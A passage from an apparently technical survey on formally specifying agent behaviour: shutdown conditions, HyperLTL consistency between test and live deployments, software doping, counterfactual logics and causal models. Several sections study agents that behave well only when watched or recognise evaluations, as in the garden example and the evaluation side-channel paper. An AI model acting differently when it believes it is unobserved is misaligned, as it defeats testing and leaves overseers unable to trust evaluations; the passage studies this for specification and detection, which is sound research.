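Nayebi claims that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions across a certain class of environments. The claim rests on strong assumptions, namely that shutdown gives no reward, catastrophic states give a positive reward, and tampering gives more than twice the best legitimate reward. Nayebi proposes using five separate utilities, for deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task, with weights large enough that the safety terms dominate. The total is still a single number, so the impossibility comes more from the particular rewards assumed than from having only one reward. The off-switch utility is modal in Skalse and Abate's sense, because it depends on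 whether waiting and then receiving an "off" command would lead to shutdown.

Thorstad rewrites Thornley's conditions so that they apply only in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing requests, because an agent that is about to do great harm perhaps should encourage its own shutdown. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. A timely shutdown prevents the catastrophe, so the run that actually occurs never shows whether the circumstances held. CTL* can approximate the condition on the tree of a fixed policy:

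AG((¬stop ∧ A(G ¬stop → F catastrophe)) → AX(stop → AX halt))

In words, if every continuation without a request ends in catastrophe, then the agent must obey a request made at the next step. The model has to contain continuations without a request, or the inner condition is vacuously true. In this formula, "would lead to" means "leads to on every such branch", so an agent whose actions ended in catastrophe on nine out of ten such branches could ignore the request and still satisfy the formula.

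## Comparing runs from different deployments

Policy C never breaks the approval rule, but someone who had watched it only in the test copy would wrongly expect it to delete approved records when live. A rule about single runs, such as "in the live system, every approval leads to a deletion", would exclude C, but it would also exclude a consistent policy that never deletes anything in either system. To pick out exactly the consistent policies, a rule has to compare runs.

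### Properties of sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory of rules that compare runs. Let T be the set of all runs that a policy can produce in either deployment, where the atom `live` marks which deployment each run takes place in. An ordinary property P is a set of runs, and T satisfies P if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and T satisfies H if T ∈ H.

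Every ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty made up of all subsets of P. If T₁ and T₂ are both subsets of P, so is their union. But the union of two consistent sets of runs can be inconsistent. A and the policy that never deletes are both consistent, but the union of their runs contains C's inconsistent pair. So consistency doesn't correspond to any ordinary property.

Hyperproperties can also set limits on averages. "The mean delay between a stop request and the halt, over all runs, is at most one second" is a hyperproperty because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

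Alpern and Schneider's theorem also holds for hyperproperties, so each one is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. A violation of a safety hyperproperty can always be shown from finitely many finite beginnings of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k beginnings are always enough. Consistency, as formalised below, is 2-safety, so one log from the test copy and one from the live system are enough to prove a violation.

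### A formula for consistency

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, adds quantifiers over runs to LTL:

φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ
ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

A formula is true or false of a set T of runs. ∀π means "for every run π in T", ∃π means "for some run π in T", and a_π is true at step n if the atom a is true at step n of π. The temporal operators move along all the chosen runs together, one step at a time.

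For the records agent, two abbreviations help:

same = (del_π ↔ del_π′) ∧ (halt_π ↔ halt_π′)
differ = ¬(app_π ↔ app_π′) ∨ ¬(stop_π ↔ stop_π′)

The obvious way to state consistency is "equal inputs throughout imply equal actions throughout":

∀π ∀π′. G ¬differ → G same

This fails when the operators respond to what the agent does. Suppose they never approve before step 2, and they request a stop only at the step after an unapproved deletion. Policy B deletes at step 1 of every live run, so each of its live runs has a stop request at step 2. In the test copy, B waits for approval, so no test run has a stop request. No test run therefore has the same inputs throughout as a live run, so the left side of the implication is false for every pair of a test run and a live run, and B passes.

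The formula failed because it took account of inputs that came after the deletion and in response to it. The comparison should instead run only until the inputs first differ:

∀π ∀π′. same W differ

Suppose the operators approve at step 2 in both deployments.

| Policy | Test copy | Live system | same W differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | deletes at step 3 | deletes at step 3 | true |
| B | deletes at step 3 | deletes at step 1 | false: actions differ at step 1 |
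| C | deletes at step 3 | never deletes | false: actions differ at step 3 |

The formula assumes that the operators move first within each step and the agent can respond at once. If the agent can respond only at the next step, its actions must still be the same in both runs at the step where the inputs first differ. In that case, the designer writes differ R same, where φ R ψ ("release") abbreviates ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).

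The two versions of consistency are equivalent when any input can follow any history. If two runs have the same inputs up to some step but different actions at that step, the operators could have given both runs the same inputs from then on, and the resulting pair also violates the simpler formula.

Consistency is useful because it carries results from the test copy over to the live system. Suppose a consistent policy obeys the approval rule in every test run, and the test operators can send any sequence of inputs that the live operators can. Then the policy also obeys the rule when live. Otherwise, some live run would contain a deletion with no approval up to that point. The test operators could send the same inputs one by one, consistency would force the same actions, and the test run would break the rule too. However, the argument requires the policy to obey the rule in every test run,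 and finite testing covers only some of them.

HyperLTL's step-by-step comparison can also be too strict. If the live database takes one step longer to answer, A deletes at step 4 instead of step 3 and fails the comparison. Some definitions in computer security avoid this by ignoring repeated states when they compare runs, and extensions of HyperLTL handle runs that advance at different speeds.

### Noninterference and software doping

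Computer security has dealt with requirements of this kind since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference. Their definition requires that commands from high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale, 2023) gives a simpler version for deterministic programs: two executions that start with equal public inputs must produce equal public outputs.

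In the records example, the deployment is the secret, the operators' inputs are the public inputs, and the agent's actions are the public outputs. A policy is consistent if someone who saw only the inputs and actions could not tell which system it was running in. The purpose differs from that in security, where the engineer wants to keep the observer ignorant. Here the operators know which system is live, and the agent may know too, as long as it doesn't act on that knowledge.

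Not all variants of noninterference suit agents. Observational determinism, as defined in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), compares the public inputs of two runs only at step 0 and, if they match, requires equal outputs forever. This works for a program that reads its input once, but not for an agent in a long exchange with operators. Generalised noninterference allows for nondeterministic systems. For any two runs, it requires a third run with the secret inputs of one and the public inputs and outputs of the other. No finite set of observations can refute this, because the third run might exist unobserved.

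The closest precedent for the problem of test and live systems is research on software doping, in which a manufacturer secretly makes software work against its users or the public. The best-known case is diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only when it detected a test. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) defines clean software by comparing runs from different but compatible starting states. For instance, a printer should produce the same printout and alerts with any compatible cartridge. The paper states this as a hyperproperty and uses HyperLTL to analyse programs that interact with their surroundings.

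### Checking pairs of runs

Self-composition reduces a claim about pairs of runs to a claim about single runs. The designer takes a model of the policy in the test copy and a model of the policy in the live system, and builds a third model whose states are pairs (s, t). This model can move from (s, t) to (s′, t′) if s can move to s′ and t can move to t′. The atoms of the test copy get the index 1 and those of the live system the index 2. Each run of the paired model is then a test run and a live run side by side, so the policy is consistent across the two systems exactly when every paired run satisfies the LTL formula

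((del₁ ↔ del₂) ∧ (halt₁ ↔ halt₂)) W (¬(app₁ ↔ app₂) ∨ ¬(stop₁ ↔ stop₂))

An ordinary LTL checker can decide this. If the two models have m and n states, the paired model has at most m × n states.

Self-composition doesn't work directly for a rule such as "for every test run, some live run has the same inputs and actions". An LTL checker can establish that all paired runs satisfy a formula, or that at least one does, but not that every test run has a matching live run. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), an early paper on HyperLTL, gives this as a reason for a separate logic. In a later talk, *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider describes a way to extend self-composition to a larger class that includes the security conditions he had come across.

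The pattern of quantifiers also largely determines the computational complexity. Finkbeiner's survey gives the following results, with the complexity of model checking measured in the size of the model.

| Quantifiers | Does a given finite model satisfy the formula? | Does any set of runs satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| only ∀, or only ∃ | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ∃ first, then ∀ | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
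| ∀ first, then ∃ | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| k changes between ∀ and ∃ | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable in general |

NL (nondeterministic logarithmic space) lies within polynomial time, so consistency is among the easier properties to check once a model exists. Each further switch between "for all" and "there exists" adds an exponential to the complexity of checking, but few properties of practical interest need more than one or two switches.

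The right-hand column matters when a designer wants to compare specifications. One formula implies another if no set of runs satisfies the first and violates the second. When both formulas use only ∀, checking this means checking whether a formula with ∃ before ∀ is satisfiable, which is decidable. The tool EAHyper can therefore confirm that "same actions until the inputs differ" implies the simpler version of consistency.

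### Learning policies from HyperLTL formulas

Checking requires a finished policy. Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, instead use HyperLTL formulas to train policies by reinforcement learning. Their run variables stand for the paths of different agents in a shared environment with unknown transition probabilities. In the main example, a firefighter and a medic move on a grid. The formula has the form ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, meaning that for every path of the firefighter there is a path of the medic such that

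- the firefighter reaches every fire and the medic reaches every victim;
- the two always stay within communication range;
- the medic enters no burning cell before the firefighter has been there.

HypRL first removes the existential quantifier by Skolemization. The statement "for every τ₁ there is a τ₂ such that ψ" is true exactly when there is a function f such that ψ holds of τ₁ and f(τ₁) for every τ₁. The medic's policy serves as f, and its actions can depend on the firefighter's path so far.

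HypRL then replaces truth values with scores. The condition "distance < 3" gets the score 3 − distance, which is positive when the condition holds and grows as the distance shrinks. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher, while "always" takes the lowest score over all steps and "eventually" takes the highest. A standard learning algorithm uses the score of the paths so far as its reward. Hsu and colleagues wrote these scoring functions by hand for each formula.

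In one set of experiments, Hsu and colleagues tested HypRL on four maps where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. They compared it with the same learning algorithm (CQ-learning) under a hand-designed reward, and with a version that had a shield to block unsafe moves. The results are averages after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Hand-designed reward | With shield | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
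| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

HypRL was much faster on three maps, but on two of them its agents still collided, which the formula forbids at every step. On the 3 × 3 wildfire grid, it cut the steps needed to reach all victims from 787 to 144. On the 5 × 5 grid, it needed about 8,060 steps, while the baseline had not reached all victims after 10,000. It also collected more treasure in the Deep Sea Treasure benchmark and found more matches in a domino puzzle.

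The policies with the best expected score do not always have the highest probability of satisfying the formula, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues claim. Suppose the formula requires an agent to eventually reach a goal 101 cells away, and the agent's score is 1 minus its smallest distance from the goal so far. One action takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck where it is, for an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1. Another action always takes it to a dead end one cell from the goal, for a score of 0. The second action has the higher expected score even though it never satisfies the formula.

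None of the case studies involves one policy in two deployments. HypRL learns a separate policy for each run variable, so in the records example it could learn one policy for the test copy and another for the live system. To train a single consistent agent, a designer would have to require the same policy in both, and either hide which deployment it is in or penalise any use of that information.

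### Which differences to allow

The consistency formula rejects both B and C, although C's only fault is too much caution when live. Operators may well want an agent to be more careful with real data. To allow this, a designer can require only that the agent never gets ahead of its test behaviour when live. Let done be true from the moment the agent has deleted the record. Then the formula is

∀π ∀π′. (¬live_π ∧ live_π′) → ((done_π′ → done_π) W differ)

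The formula requires that, given the same inputs, the agent has deleted the record in the live system by any step only if it has also deleted it in the test copy by that step. A and C satisfy this, and B violates it at step 1. If the formula used del instead of done, it would reject an agent that deletes the record one step later in the live system than in the test copy, because it would require a deletion in the test copy at the same step as the live one.

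The designer can also name the facts about a deployment that the agent may respond to, much as declassification in security permits the intended release of secret information. If the agent may be more careful when there is no backup, the designer adds an atom for the backup to the list of inputs in `differ`. But if the test copy always has a backup and the live system never does, the inputs differ at step 0 in every comparison of the two, so any policy passes. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes the main purpose of theories of information flow as working out which interactions between users are admissible, but no logic can settle that for the designer.

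The formulas also stop comparing at the first difference in inputs, and after that the agent can do anything. Two real exchanges almost never have identical inputs, if only because of the date. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) uses a more tolerant definition, in which a function of the distance between two runs' inputs limits the distance between their outputs at each step. This suits numerical quantities such as speed and emissions. For a language model it is much harder to choose a good distance, since "delete it" and "don't delete it" are close as strings of text but should lead to opposite actions. (Counterfactual operators over runs take yet another approach and compare a run with the most similar alternatives.)

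A policy that deletes everything without approval in both systems is still consistent, so the designer must combine the consistency requirement with rules about single runs, such as ∀π. ¬del_π W app_π.

### Randomised policies

Language models usually sample their outputs from a probability distribution, and the formulas above don't handle this well. Suppose that after approval a policy deletes with probability 0.5 in both systems. It treats the systems alike, but two of its runs with the same inputs can have different actions, so it fails the ∀∀ formula. The weaker rule "for every run in one system, some run in the other has the same inputs and actions" accepts this policy. But it also accepts a policy that deletes with probability 0.99 in the test copy and 0.01 in the live system, because the same runs are possible in both.

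A system can also stop satisfying the weaker rule when a developer removes some of its possible runs. Removing runs never breaks an ordinary property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a program that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs reveal nothing about the secret. If a developer removes the first two options, the program always reveals the secret. Similarly, a developer could narrow the 50:50 policy to one that always deletes in the test copy and always waits in the live system. Formulas with only ∀ don't have this problem, because fewer runs means fewer pairs to compare.

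A better definition for randomised policies requires that, for every history of inputs and actions, the total variation distance between the agent's two distributions over next actions is at most some ε. This means that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most ε. Small differences can add up over a long run. If ε is 0.01, the two systems' behaviour over 100 steps can differ by as much as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

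### Behaviour that depends on being observed

Two recent papers use mutual information to define a related problem, an agent that behaves well only when it is observed. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, wants to separate deceptive agents from agents that have simply learned the wrong goal. In Young's illustration, an owner wants a natural garden of native plants. One AI system sincerely believes that hexagons of imported tulips are beautiful. The other prefers plain grass, which is easy to maintain, and puts in native flowers only when the owner visits. The sincere system's behaviour reflects its goal whether or not anyone is watching, while the deceptive system's reflects its goal mainly when nobody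 is:

I(goal; behaviour | watched) ≪ I(goal; behaviour | unwatched)

The definition also requires watched behaviour to carry more information about the human's goal than about the agent's own, and unwatched behaviour to carry more about the agent's. Given the goal, an aligned agent's behaviour should not depend on whether it is watched, so the mutual information I(behaviour; watched or not | goal) should be close to zero.

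A single agent with a fixed goal has zero mutual information between goal and behaviour in both conditions, however deceptive it is, because mutual information requires a goal that can vary. So the inequality describes a population of possible agents with different goals, and a designer would need a probability distribution over that population to apply it. The condition for aligned agents does apply to a single agent, as a probabilistic version of consistency. But it has the same difficulty with caution, because if being watched means running in the test copy, C violates it just as B does. Young also points out that an evaluator sees only the watched behaviour, which can look the same for both kinds of failure. The paper contains no experiments.

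Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, does not refer to goals at all. The model has a hidden regime, which is either evaluation or deployment. The regime determines the probabilities of the history that the agent sees, and the agent chooses an action from that history alone. The action causes a loss between 0 and some maximum M. The "policy risk gap" is the difference between the expected losses in the two regimes, and the main theorem is the bound

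gap ≤ M × √(2 × I(history; regime))

The proof has three steps. First, the gap is at most M times the total variation distance between the agent's action distributions in the two regimes. Second, if both regimes are equally likely, this distance is at most √(2 × I(action; regime)). Third, since the agent learns about the regime only through the history, its action can't carry more information about the regime than the history does. The appendix also introduces an unnecessary factor of 2, which it later drops by convention.

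More seriously, the model allows the loss to depend on the regime, but the proof uses the same loss function for both regimes. Without this assumption the theorem is false. Suppose an agent always deletes without approval, and the loss from deletion is zero in the test copy and M in the live system. The gap is then M, even when the history carries no information about the regime and the bound is zero.

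Even with equal losses, the bound is useful only when the agent can barely tell the regimes apart. A history that fully reveals the regime carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (one bit), which gives a bound of 1.18M, worse than the trivial bound of M. To guarantee a gap below a tenth of M, the history can carry at most 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit. The total variation distance gives a tighter bound. If the best possible guess at the regime is right with probability p, the gap is at most (2p − 1)M, so an agent that guesses correctly three times in four could have a gap of up to half the maximum loss. Santos-Grueiro cites evidence that language models already recognise evaluations at rates well above chance.

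The bound suggests making it harder for an agent to tell which regime it is in, and Santos-Grueiro tries this by fine-tuning two small language models. During training, a classifier predicts the regime from the model's last layer, and the model is penalised when the classifier succeeds. This could suppress the unwanted behaviour in all three test cases, but the behaviour did not closely track how well the classifier could identify the regime. In one case, about half the training pressure needed to stop the behaviour was enough to reduce the classifier to guessing. In another, the behaviour stopped even though the classifier could still identify the regime. The tests were also very simple. They used a handful of fixed prompts, with cues such as the year or the user's stated beliefs in place of real differences between evaluation and deployment.

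Consistency also doesn't require hiding the regime from the agent. Policy A may know that it is running in the live system and still wait for approval. But an agent that can't tell where it is running can't be more careful with real data, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that performance may suffer on tasks that legitimately depend on the deployment.

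## Counterfactual conditionals and causal models

The consistency formula in HyperLTL compares two runs only until their inputs first differ. A counterfactual conditional has the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". It compares one run with the most similar runs in which A is true, so it still applies when no two runs share the same inputs. People already state guarantees this way, for example "if the operators had asked the agent to stop, it would have stopped". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several accounts of when such a statement is true. The two that matter most for specifications are based on similarity between possible worlds and intervention in a causal model.

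### Truth in the closest worlds

David Lewis gave the standard similarity account in *Counterfactuals* (1973). A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and an A-world is one in which A is true. For each world w it needs a relation ≤, where v ≤ u means that v is at least as similar to w as u is. Worlds that the relation does not rank are inaccessible and play no part. For an agent, the worlds can simply be runs. Lewis writes the conditional as A □→ C, where the box and the arrow form a single symbol. It is true at w if either

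- no accessible world satisfies A, or
- some accessible world v satisfies A, and every world u ≤ v satisfies A → C.

If there are closest A-worlds, Lewis's clause means that C holds in all of them. The clause is longer than that because it also covers cases where there are none. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) uses a model of an elevator to show that such cases are common among infinite runs. Suppose the records agent writes to a log at every step, and let A be "the agent eventually stops logging for good". The later logging ends in an A-run, the closer that run is to the actual one, so no A-run is closest. The short definition "C holds in all the closest A-runs" would then make every conclusion true, including "it would have logged fewer than ten entries". Lewis's clause makes that conclusion false, because every A-run has a closer one with at least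 ten entries.

Robert Stalnaker's account of 1968 assumes that there is always exactly one closest A-world, and the conditional is true if C holds there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* traces much of the debate over this assumption to a law that it brings with it, conditional excluded middle:

(A □→ C) ∨ (A □→ ¬C)

Suppose the operators never approved, but if they had, the agent would have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to delete or wait. On Lewis's account, a world in which it deletes and one in which it waits are equally close to the actual world, so "it would have deleted" and "it would have waited" are both false. On Stalnaker's account, one or the other is true, though there may be nothing that determines which. An auditor who refutes "it would have deleted" can therefore infer "it would not have deleted" on Stalnaker's account, but only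 "it might not have deleted" on Lewis's.

### Strengthening the antecedent

Suppose the operators have not asked the agent to stop, and no deletion is in progress. The agent halts on request when it is idle, but finishes any deletion it has started.

| World | Stop request | Deletion in progress | Agent halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | no | no | no |
| v | yes | no | yes |
| u | yes | yes | no |

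World v is closer to w than u is, because u also adds a deletion. The agent halts in v, so stop □→ halt is true at w. The closest world with a request during a deletion is u, where the agent does not halt, so (stop ∧ del) □→ halt is false at w. Therefore "if asked to stop, it would stop" does not entail "if asked to stop during a deletion, it would stop".

A guarantee that the agent halts in every accessible world with a request also covers requests made during a deletion. World u refutes that guarantee but leaves the closest-world guarantee true. The closest-world guarantee is therefore weaker, and a buyer would be wrong to read it as covering requests made during a deletion.

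Chaining guarantees fails for the same reason. "If asked during a deletion, it would be asked" is trivially true, and "if asked, it would halt" is true at w, but "if asked during a deletion, it would halt" is false. A restricted form of strengthening holds. If A □→ B and A □→ C are true, then (A ∧ B) □→ C is true, because the closest A-worlds all satisfy B and so are also the closest (A ∧ B)-worlds. When the relation ranks every pair of worlds, B only has to hold in some of the closest A-worlds. The stop guarantee then extends to deletions if, in some of the closest worlds where a request arrives, it arrives during a deletion.

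Lewis deliberately made the counterfactual conditional weak, so that it ignores worlds too unlike the actual one. His example was "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which a world where kangaroos use crutches should not refute. Likewise, a world in which lightning destroys the server as the request arrives should not refute a claim about how the agent responds to requests. This is a problem for safety because a world's similarity to the actual one doesn't measure how probable it is or how easily an adversary could bring it about. An attacker who wants a deletion to go through will choose a moment when the agent ignores requests, even if that requires a world very unlike the actual one.

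Kai von Fintel proposed in 2001 that a conditional covers all accessible worlds in which its antecedent is true, and that context determines which worlds are accessible. On this proposal, as described in *Towards a Modal Logic of Causal Counterfactuals* (Lai and Pustejovsky, 2019), evaluating a conditional adds some worlds in which the antecedent is true to the accessible ones, and they remain accessible afterwards. Strengthening the antecedent is then valid within a fixed context. "If asked, it would stop" is true when someone first says it, and becomes false once someone else mentions deletions. A written guarantee therefore has to fix the context by listing the circumstances it covers.

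### A logic of similar runs

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines Lewis's conditional with LTL and an operator for knowledge in a logic called YLTL, where the Y stands for "why". The formula K_a φ ("a knows that φ") holds at step n of a run if φ holds at step n of every run that has given agent a the same observations up to that step. The conditional φ □→ ψ compares runs at the same step, and each agent can have its own similarity relation.

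A designer writes the similarity relation as a temporal formula about three runs. In the paper's main example, run π₁ is at least as similar to π as π₂ is if, at every step, π₂ differs from π on every listed atom on which π₁ does. This relation leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose nobody asked the agent to stop. Adding a request from Ann gives one run, adding a request from Ben gives another, and the relation does not rank these two runs. Lewis's clause then gives the wrong result, because it requires only one suitable run v. Choosing Ann's run as v makes "if Ann or Ben had asked, it would have been Ann" true, and choosing Ben's run makes "if Ann or Ben had asked, it would have been Ben" true as well.

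The repair is the "universal would" that Finkbeiner and Siber introduced in 2023. It requires that for every accessible run ρ that satisfies A, there is a run v ≤ ρ that also satisfies A, such that every run u ≤ v satisfies A → C. Under this clause, both sentences about Ann and Ben are false. The clause agrees with Lewis's on relations that rank every pair of runs. Philosophers had arrived at the same repair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* gives an equivalent clause for orderings with unranked pairs.

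The worked example in the 2025 paper is a hiring system. In each round a recruiter privately chooses a job and a gender, an applicant applies with a job and a gender at the same moment, and an offer follows if both match. The requirement is that an applicant who gets no offer knows what would have produced one:

G(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

Here the large "or" ranges over pairs of attributes α and β of the applicant, and ◇→ is the "might" version of the conditional, which holds if some closest run satisfies the right side. Suppose a woman applied for an IT job when the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If the system reveals the recruiter's choice after the round, the recruiter made that same choice in every run that looks the same to the applicant. In each of these runs, the smallest change that makes her a woman applying for sales leads to an offer, so the requirement holds at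 this step. If the system hides the choice, a run in which the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting also looks the same to her, and in that run the change to sales doesn't lead to an offer. Every other pair of attributes fails in the same way, so the requirement fails. The applicant can bring about the same outcomes in both systems, so the formula distinguishes them only by what she knows.

The same formula describes the operators with stop codes x and y, who don't know which code would work because their screen hides the agent's mode. Suppose they have sent neither. They know that some code might have halted the agent, because in each mode one of the closest runs in which they send a code ends in a halt. But neither K_ops(x □→ halt) nor K_ops(y □→ halt) is true. Strategy logics express this as a lack of ability, while YLTL expresses it as ignorance about a particular past moment, which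 is the form an investigator needs after an incident.

YLTL can also compare deployments. Let the similarity relation track approvals, stop requests and the live flag, and suppose that the policy is deterministic. Then a test run matches its live counterpart if it satisfies

G(del ↔ (live □→ del))

With an approval at step 2, policy A deletes at step 3 in both systems, and the formula holds. Policy B fails at step 1, where it would have deleted if live, and policy C fails at step 3, where it would not have deleted if live. Unlike the HyperLTL formula, this one keeps comparing after the inputs diverge. If live operators always ask B to stop after its early deletion, the closest live run includes that request. But the formula can unfairly fail a policy that treats approvals the same way in both systems. If live operators always approve one step later than test operators, A deletes one step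 later when live and fails.

Finkbeiner and Siber's 2023 logic does not allow conditionals inside other conditionals or temporal operators. They proved that an algorithm can decide whether at least one run satisfies a formula, and whether a particular run that ends in a repeating loop satisfies it. Both results require that the similarity relation and the set of possible runs can be defined in QPTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over atoms. The 2025 logic allows arbitrary nesting and adds operators for knowledge, but lacks those quantifiers. For this logic, they proved that an algorithm can decide whether a finite system satisfies a formula. The proof translates the formula into a first-order logic that already had a decision procedure and whose variables range over the steps of runs.

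Each nested conditional or knowledge operator can make the current procedure exponentially slower, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time. Finkbeiner and Siber reply that checking formulas about knowledge and time is no easier without conditionals, and that useful formulas have few nested operators. As of 2025 they had not built a practical tool, so it is unknown whether the procedure is fast enough for real systems.

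### Intervention in a structural causal model

The rival account replaces similarity with mechanisms. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, follow Judea Pearl in defining a structural causal model as having four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values the model determines;
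- for each Vᵢ, a function fᵢ that computes it from some of the other variables and some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution P(U).

An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Y_x(u) is the value Y takes in this altered model when the background variables U have the values u. "If X had been x, Y would have been y" is true in the situation u if Y_x(u) = y. When u is unknown, we first update P(U) on everything that actually happened, then replace the function for X, and finally compute the probability of Y = y in the altered model with the updated distribution.

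Strengthening the antecedent fails in causal models, as it does in possible-worlds semantics, so a guarantee about one change may not hold when other changes are made with it. Suppose the agent halts exactly when there is a stop request and no deletion is in progress, so halt = stop ∧ ¬del, and del is actually 0. Setting stop to 1 gives halt = 1, but setting both stop and del to 1 gives halt = 0.

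A sentence such as "suppose the operators had not approved" has at least four readings, which can give different answers. Take a small model with these mechanisms:

- the operators are on duty with probability 0.9, and approve exactly when they are on duty;
- independently, an intruder is in the system with probability 0.001;
- the log shows an approval if the operators approved or an intruder forged the entry;
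- the agent deletes exactly when the log shows an approval.

An investigator knows that the operators gave their approval, the log showed the approval, and the agent deleted the record. The investigator wants to know what would have happened without the approval.

| Reading | Operators on duty | Intruder present | Agent deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervention, log entry kept | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
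| Closest world | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Closest model | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Conditioning treats "no approval" as evidence alongside the log entry, which implies that nobody was on duty and that only an intruder can explain the entry. The intervention sets the approval to "no" directly and removes its link to who was on duty, so the probability that someone was on duty stays at 0.9. But if the investigator still keeps the log entry as evidence, an intruder remains the only explanation for it.

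Under the closest-world reading, the log can change too. Everything that did not depend on the approval stays the same, so the operators were on duty, the log shows nothing unless an intruder happened to be present, and the agent almost certainly does not delete. Pearl's three-step calculation gives the same answer.

The closest-model reading is for cases where no small change to the world is enough. If the investigator gave the approval herself and has emails and recordings of it, she can remove the approval from the model held by an outsider who knows only how sessions usually go, instead of imagining all that evidence away. The result describes a typical session, so it no longer depends on who was on duty that day.

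The closest-world reading is natural for an inquiry into a particular deletion, because if nobody had approved, the other log entry would not have existed. Conditioning is right when the investigator is unsure whether an approval took place. A designer who instructs an agent to proceed "as if nobody had approved" has to choose among these readings, because two of them lead the agent to conclude that it is under attack.

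### What experiments leave open

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers. The first covers association, such as how likely a deletion is given that the deployment is live. The second covers intervention, such as how likely a deletion would be if someone made the deployment live. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular run that took place in the test copy and ended without a deletion would have ended differently if it had been live.

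Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the layers are almost always distinct. A lower layer settles a higher one for a given model if every model that gives the same answers to all lower-layer questions also gives the same answers to all higher-layer questions. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that this happens only for a set of models of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being in that set. To answer a question at one layer, an analyst needs data or assumptions from that layer or a higher one, no matter how much lower-layer data or computing time is available.

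Two randomised policies illustrate the difference between the second and third layers. Let U be a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1, and let live be 1 in the live system and 0 in the test copy. The steady policy deletes when U = 1, and the switching policy deletes when U differs from live.

| Coin U | Deployment | Steady policy | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | test | waits | waits |
| 0 | live | waits | deletes |
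| 1 | test | deletes | deletes |
| 1 | live | deletes | waits |

The steady policy and the switching policy each delete in half of their test runs and half of their live runs. An analyst who sees only actions can't tell them apart, even after randomly assigning a million runs to test or live. But if a given test run had been live, the switching policy would always have acted differently, while the steady policy never would have.

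How precisely experiments can determine the probability that a run would have differed depends on the deletion rates. Suppose a policy deletes with probability p in the test copy and q in the live system, and let b be the probability that the same coin would produce a deletion in both. The probability that a run would have differed is then p + q − 2b. Given p and q, b can be anywhere from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q), so this probability is between |p − q| and min(p + q, 2 − p − q). If p = q = 0.5, it can be anything from 0 to 1. If p = q = 0.01, it is at most 0.02, so experiments nearly determine it for policies that rarely delete. For a deterministic policy, p and q are each 0 or 1, and experiments determine it exactly.

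If the coin is truly random and nobody else can see it, only the rates matter, because the two policies destroy the same number of records. But software usually draws its random numbers from a seed, and test engineers often fix the seed to make their results repeatable. With a seed that gives U = 0, the switching policy never deletes in the test copy and always deletes when live. Fixing the seed also gets around the theorem, which applies to analysts who see only the variables outside the agent. Someone who controls U can rerun the agent with the same coin flip in the other deployment and observe what it does.

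Even a language model's weights may not determine what it would have done in a different deployment. Suppose the model gives "delete" and "wait" probability 0.5 each in both deployments. The sampling software draws a number between 0 and 1 and selects the first action on a list if the number is below 0.5, and the second otherwise. If the list has the same order in both deployments, the same draw selects the same action, which gives the steady policy. If the order is reversed in the live deployment, the same draw selects a different action there, which gives the switching policy. So a counterfactual guarantee about single runs has to cover the sampler as well as the model.

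### Counterfactual questions about trained agents

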